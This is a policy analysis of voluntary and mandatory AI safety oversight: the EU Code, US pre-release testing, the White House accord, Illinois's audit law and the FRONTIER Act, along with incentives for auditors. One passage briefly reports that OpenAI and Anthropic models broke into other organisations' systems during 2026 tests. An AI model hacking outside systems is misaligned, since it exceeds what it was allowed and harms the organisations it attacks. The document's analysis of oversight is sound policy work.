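xAI's partial signature is weak evidence against the simplest version of adverse selection. xAI had a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic or Google, yet it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected those on documentation and copyright. If developers had to sign the whole Code or none of it, xAI might have stayed out. Voluntary certification could similarly attract more developers if it let them choose which risks a verifier checked.

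### How the EU has treated companies that did not sign

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that they apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so 3% would be about $6 billion.

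The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. If Mätzler is right, a company that doesn't sign has to meet much the same requirements without the Code's ready-made method.

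So far, signing has not protected developers from questions after safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about such incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The Commission does not appear to have fined Meta or any other company that stayed out. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether non-signatories will face consequences for not signing.

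Meta is the best-known developer absent from the Code, and its absence could become more important as its models improve. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Wonder model matches ChatGPT and Claude, so it may be one of the most capable models. Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, a choice that affects what it must file in Europe.

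### Testing before release in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first federal testing agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The agreements gave government staff access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in 2026. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review, and that the Trump administration was pressing it to do so.

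On 2 June 2026, an executive order gave officials 60 days to draw up a framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to the public. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that taking part is voluntary and that the order says the framework is not a licensing requirement. The White House decided to keep the details confidential and share them only with selected companies.

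Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting on 4 August to review the draft. Attendance does not show that a company agreed to submit its models, and there is no public list of those that did. Semafor noted that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Companies that stay out may not know what the framework involves.

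The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. In June, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. After seeing this, another developer might show officials its next model early, regardless of what it thought of the testing. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials one of its models before release. These examples are weak evidence of who would hire a private verifier that cannot block a product.

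### The White House accord

The accord contains the broadest promise of outside audits that American developers have made, and Meta was behind it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the executives met President Trump for lunch a few days later. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

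Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord in which each agreed to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams training and running the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems |
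| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them |

The text sets no penalties or deadlines. It also has no rule on who counts as independent, the gap that Desai criticised, so the auditor could be, for example, a firm that helped design the controls. Each company decides how much the auditor sees, and the text doesn't require companies to publish the results.

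Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage committing the companies to the controls whether or not they become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Read the deal* (2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

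Signing required very little of the companies. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices. Anthropic could probably satisfy the third layer with METR's existing work, and Google with the audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, the nonprofit auditor. When joining is this easy, even the riskiest firm should join, as with the easy paperwork check in the three-firm example, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a signature.

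Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch. Bezos is not Amazon's chief executive, so he may not have been able to commit the company, but that does not explain why Microsoft did not sign. Both companies had already signed the EU Code, which has far more detailed requirements and is tied to a law with large fines, so their missing signatures are poor evidence that they are careless.

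In 15 months, Meta refused a detailed European code, held out against federal testing and then drafted a one-page accord that let each company choose its own auditor. Meta seems to accept voluntary schemes when it controls the terms. The theory of forestalling regulation also predicts this behaviour, since several of the executives had called for a slowdown in AI development and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from those calls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Zuckerberg presented it as a start that the whole industry could accept.

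Meta may prove more open to outside checks than its earlier refusals suggested. It has now publicly promised to hire an external auditor, a promise it had not made in 2025. A serious report from a credible auditor would be much better evidence of that openness than Meta's signature.

### Did signatories keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

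The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But the study could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would have scored zero.

The seven companies that signed first scored about 69% on average, compared with about 45% for the eight in the second round. Apple scored 13%. The Climate Challenge programme showed a similar pattern, with early members cutting emissions more than late ones. But the second round included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not training frontier models, so some of the promises did not fit them well.

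Some of the promises were also worded so loosely that they are hard to break. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to develop tools to identify audio and images that their systems produced, which an outsider can check. But they promised to work with others on common technical standards only "as appropriate", so a grader has to decide what this required.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was easier to check, because the 20 companies that signed agreed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, which tracks these documents, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from METR's count.

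Some companies that published a framework were late to finalise it or act on it. xAI released a draft in time for the summit but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which followed weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was honouring them. The commitments include no sanctions, so no company was formally penalised.

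The number of developers with safety frameworks is now a weaker sign of voluntary participation. California's SB 53 has required large developers to have one since January 2026, and the EU Code's safety chapter requires one from its signatories. Developers that publish a framework now may simply be obeying the law.

### Are the companies that join more careful?

One rough test is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation. A panel of experts grades developers using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, a score of 2 was a C and a score of 1 was a D.

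| Developer | Score, December 2025 | EU Code's safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | 1.17 | Signed | Signed |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Meta | 1.10 | Not signed | Signed |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | Not signed | Not signed |

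The four developers that signed the safety chapter have the four highest scores. If signing were unrelated to the scores, that would happen only about once in 70 times. Signing probably did not cause the pattern, because xAI already scored above Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek in the July 2025 edition, which came out before the Commission published its first list of signatories.

This supports the fear that careful developers join and others stay out, but less strongly than it seems. The gap between xAI and Zhipu is only 0.05, so a slightly different panel could have reversed their order. Three of the four absentees are Chinese, and they may have stayed out because Europe is a minor market for them. Among the five American developers, Meta is the only absentee and has the lowest score, but an absentee picked at random would have the lowest score one time in five.

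The index is not fully independent of the schemes, because its graders give credit for safety frameworks and for sharing information. A company that likes working with outsiders will tend to score well and to join schemes, even though it may only be more open than its rivals and not more careful.

The accord shows no such pattern. All five American developers in the index signed it, with scores from 1.10 to 2.67. Careful and less careful companies seem to make different choices about joining only when a scheme's requirements are burdensome, as the participation condition predicts. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and Moonshot are not in the index, so it cannot help explain why some of them stayed out of certain schemes.

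A high score does not mean that a developer is low-risk either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five schemes and lead the index, yet their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day OpenAI signed the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Ranking developers by their number of incidents would be unfair, however, because those that monitor their models well will discover and disclose more.

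With so few companies, even a large difference in behaviour between careful and risky developers could go unnoticed. If there were six of each, and each careful developer had an 80% chance of joining a scheme and each risky one a 50% chance, there would still be a 20% chance that at least as many risky developers as careful ones would join. It would be just as easy to mistake one company's policy for a pattern among risky developers, because Meta is both the only major American developer to have fully refused the EU Code and the only reported holdout from federal testing.

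## When does a voluntary scheme become mandatory in practice?

A voluntary scheme becomes mandatory in practice when a firm that refuses to join loses access to a market it cannot do without. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and still offers its products in Europe. It might have signed if refusing had shut it out of that market.

A voluntary scheme becomes mandatory in practice when a firm can't stay in business without joining, which is a stricter test than whether joining is profitable. At a standard of 7, the riskiest of the three invented firms would lose $19 million a year by joining. Suppose it also earns $25 million a year from government contracts, and the government required a certificate to keep them. The firm would join, but it could still give up the contracts and stay in business. If every bank that handled its customers' payments required a certificate, the firm would have to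 close if it refused to join.

Firms can lose the choice in four ways, each of which has happened in another industry.

| How the choice disappears | Example | What a firm loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A law adopts the scheme | Hospital accreditation | Medicare payments, unless it passes a government inspection instead |
| A large buyer requires it | Cybersecurity certification for defence contractors | Defence contracts |
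| A gatekeeper requires it | The payment card security standard | The ability to take cards |
| Nearly all rivals join | Safety marks on electrical goods | Space in shops and approval from inspectors |

### Hospitals and defence contractors

American medical and hospital associations set up the Joint Commission in 1951 to accredit hospitals that volunteered. When Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, it treated accredited hospitals as meeting most of the programme's conditions for payment. The Joint Commission had already accredited thousands of hospitals, so the government could start paying them without inspecting them all first.

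A hospital can decline accreditation, but it must then pass a state inspection to receive Medicare's money. Few general hospitals could survive without that money, so in practice they can choose only who inspects them. In 2018, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 hospitals and found that accredited hospitals did not have significantly lower death rates than those inspected by the state. The study compared two kinds of inspection, so it can't show whether hospitals would be worse without any inspection.

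Defence contractors lost the option of vouching for their own security. From the end of 2017, those that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to follow 110 federal security requirements, but the Defense Department mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2018, news broke that Chinese government hackers had stolen details of an undersea weapons project from a Navy contractor. A year later, the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules.

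The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which uses outside assessors. The first version, in 2020, had five levels. Small contractors complained about the cost, and in 2021 the department cut the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. The requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, the rule would make outside certification a normal condition of contracts involving sensitive information. The department had estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need it.

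CMMC is mandatory in practice for a company that makes only fighter jet parts, but not for one that can sell to airlines instead. Frontier developers are more like the second company. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work in early 2026, but its revenue still grew 45% between the second and third quarters. If the Pentagon required AI certification, Anthropic would face pressure to join but could not be forced to.

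### Card payments and electrical goods

In December 2004, the main card networks combined their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The networks have no direct contract with most shops. They impose the standard on the banks that process card payments, and the banks impose it on the shops.

Many large retailers were slow to comply with the payment card industry's data security standard until money was at stake. In December 2006, Visa announced $20 million in rewards for banks whose biggest merchants met the standard, and monthly fines for banks whose merchants did not. By the end of 2007, about three-quarters of the largest American merchants had complied. Nevada wrote the standard into law in 2009, after the card networks had made it hard for merchants to refuse.

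Large merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Neither guarantees security. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen the details of 40 million cards from it.

Insurers cannot play the card networks' role in frontier AI because their policies cover too little of what a developer could owe. Cloud companies would be better placed, because many developers rent their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But unlike Visa, which does not compete with the shops that accept its cards, these three also develop AI models, so a rival they turned away could accuse them of using safety to suppress competition.

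The safety mark on electrical goods spread more gradually. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Cities adopted the National Electrical Code, first issued in 1897, and their inspectors came to rely on UL's lists of approved equipment. Federal workplace rules in the 1970s named UL and one other laboratory as examples of acceptable testers, and in 1988 the government set up a system for recognising their competitors.

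No general federal law requires household toasters to carry a safety mark, but many large retailers refuse to stock toasters without one. They lose little by refusing, because nearly all other toasters have a mark. Frontier models are harder to replace. Some federal agencies, for example, began using Anthropic's Mythos despite the president's ban. If the one developer without a certificate had the best model, many customers would probably buy from it anyway.

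Lawyers could also use widespread certification against a developer that stayed out, by presenting its missing audit as a sign of negligence.

### A programme that nobody needed

Performance Track, a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 2000, never became mandatory in practice. Members promised to do more for the environment than the law required, and in return the agency gave them fewer routine inspections and less paperwork. No major buyer, bank or insurer insisted on membership, so a factory that stayed out lost almost nothing.

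In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general looked at 30 members of the agency's Performance Track programme and found that only two had met all their commitments. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* criticised the programme in 2008, and the agency's new leadership ended it the following year. A voluntary AI scheme that depends on one government sponsor could end just as quickly. The Joint Commission was harder to abolish because hospitals used its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

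### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make developers hire outside auditors. The requirement covers developers that had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

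Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start on 1 January 2028. The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

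The fines are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a court can impose at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit might cost about $2 million, so a developer would save little by refusing one, but the fines alone would not deter a developer with something serious to hide.

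A developer could avoid the law by leaving Illinois, which has about 4% of the American population. A company with $20 billion in revenue, half of it from the United States, might lose $400 million a year by leaving. It would also have to stop national customers from using its models in their Chicago offices. For such a company, the audit is mandatory in practice as well as in law. A foreign developer with few customers in Illinois could leave much more easily.

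Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. That is true of publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, but only Illinois requires an audit. A developer can also satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as at least equivalent, though no such federal law exists yet.

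### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for a federal law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire the kind of licensed verifier that Fathom first promoted as voluntary.

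| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | A federally licensed IVO, as well as the auditor |
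| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework and the law's rules for it? | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | IVO reports at least every six months |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Not passed | Not passed |

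A company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million. The requirement to hire one would take effect only a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified verifiers could delay it indefinitely.

An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could allow some very dangerous models. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. Another verifier might put the chance at 3%, which would raise the expected damage to $300 billion, and the model would fail.

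The bill would require developers to undergo the check, but not to pass it before selling a model. A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was addressing any problems, and the IVO would then give its opinion of the response. Federal regulations could make some fixes compulsory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, or for longer after a formal finding.

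In return, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders of this kind. After the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a developer might welcome a procedure with deadlines and a right of appeal.

They would also have fewer state rules to follow, because states could no longer require developers to meet their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting rules for catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, this is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, it could cancel the first American audit mandate before any audits were done under it. California's SB 813 would probably survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

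### Where Congress stands

An earlier draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it unchanged, because it overrode too much state law and gave the federal government too little power. Nat Purser of AVERI, the nonprofit auditor, preferred the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on states and stronger audits, in comments that Capitol Releases reproduced. AVERI knows the subject well, but an audit mandate would increase demand for its work.

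Progress since then has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and that members of both parties are forming a House caucus on AI safety.

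Congress could also write the White House accord into law. But on the day the companies signed it, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "steady hands" but proposed no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

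Making the accord binding would not achieve much unless Congress also defined who counts as an independent auditor.

### Should developers be able to opt out?

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. A verifier can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a law. The Defense Department's experience supports this argument, since it had to redesign CMMC within two years of publishing it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting each IVO propose its own methods and requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete.

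There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' lawyers warn that financial auditors may not understand AI safety and that AI safety researchers may have no audit experience. Voluntary audits would give both groups time to learn before a mandate. The Joint Commission had more than a decade of practice before Medicare relied on it, while Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare.

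Critics reply that a single developer outside the scheme could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five careful developers each have a 0.4% chance of causing one in a given year, and a sixth has a 3% chance, for a total of about 5%. Suppose also that certification halves a developer's risk. If only the five careful developers join, the total falls to 4%. If the law makes all six join, it falls to 2.5%. This is essentially why Fathom decided that certification for catastrophic risks should not be optional.

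The argument assumes that audits work even at a company that did not want them. If an audit made no difference to the sixth developer, the total would still be 4% under the mandate. Outside certification had no measurable effect when Responsible Care imposed it on all its members, which is discouraging. The critics' case is therefore stronger if the law can also make developers fix what the auditors find.

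Some of the companies that would have to comply have asked for binding rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and for government power to block risky training.

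A careful developer can have an honest commercial reason to want a mandate. In the version of the three-firm example where rivals that stay out make joining more expensive, the careful firm gains only $1 million a year by joining alone. A mandate would cut its cost from $35 million to $5 million, but the certificate would no longer distinguish it from the other firms. The firm would do better under a mandate than by joining alone if a certificate that everyone held was still worth more than $6 million a year to it.

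Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used this phrase about Amodei's plan. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, made a similar charge, saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek.

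There is some evidence for a mild version of this charge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Large developers would also benefit from a federal law that removed state rules. But the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it does not seem designed to protect large developers from start-ups. Amodei's proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Companies probably have much more influence over how strict the rules are than over which rivals the rules burden.

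### How risky developers could avoid a strict check

A mandate stops a developer from avoiding audits altogether, but the developer may still be able to choose an easy one. Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a careless developer could pass by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but only very large developers would need an outside opinion on whether theirs was good enough.

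Developers would also choose their verifiers. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year from each of three clients, and being strict gives it a 30% chance of losing one of them. Being strict then costs it an average of $600,000 a year. If it is lenient, it could lose its licence and all $6 million. Being lenient is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%, and a government that has licensed only a few IVOs may hesitate to close one.

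The bill has some protections against this. Each IVO would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one. The government could also order a second assessment to check the first. But the threat of lawsuits would do little to make IVOs careful, because the bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Edelman had proposed nearly the opposite for website seals. Without immunity, however, a small nonprofit might turn down an assessment that could bankrupt it if the developer had an accident.

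California has begun to regulate who can audit AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes AB 1405, a companion to SB 813 that sets up a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits. A developer could still pick the most lenient auditor on the register.

A developer with many American customers would find it hard to avoid the FRONTIER Act by moving abroad, since the Act covers any company operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. Avoiding it would be easier for a developer that releases open-weight models from another country and has no American office or bank account. The government could fine such a company but might never collect, and people could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

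A developer could not escape either law just by keeping its models internal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's work would cover a very large developer's internal models, and Illinois requires large developers to report regularly on the risks from their internal models. But both laws define size partly by revenue, so a lab that spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not have to hire an auditor under either law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a lab.
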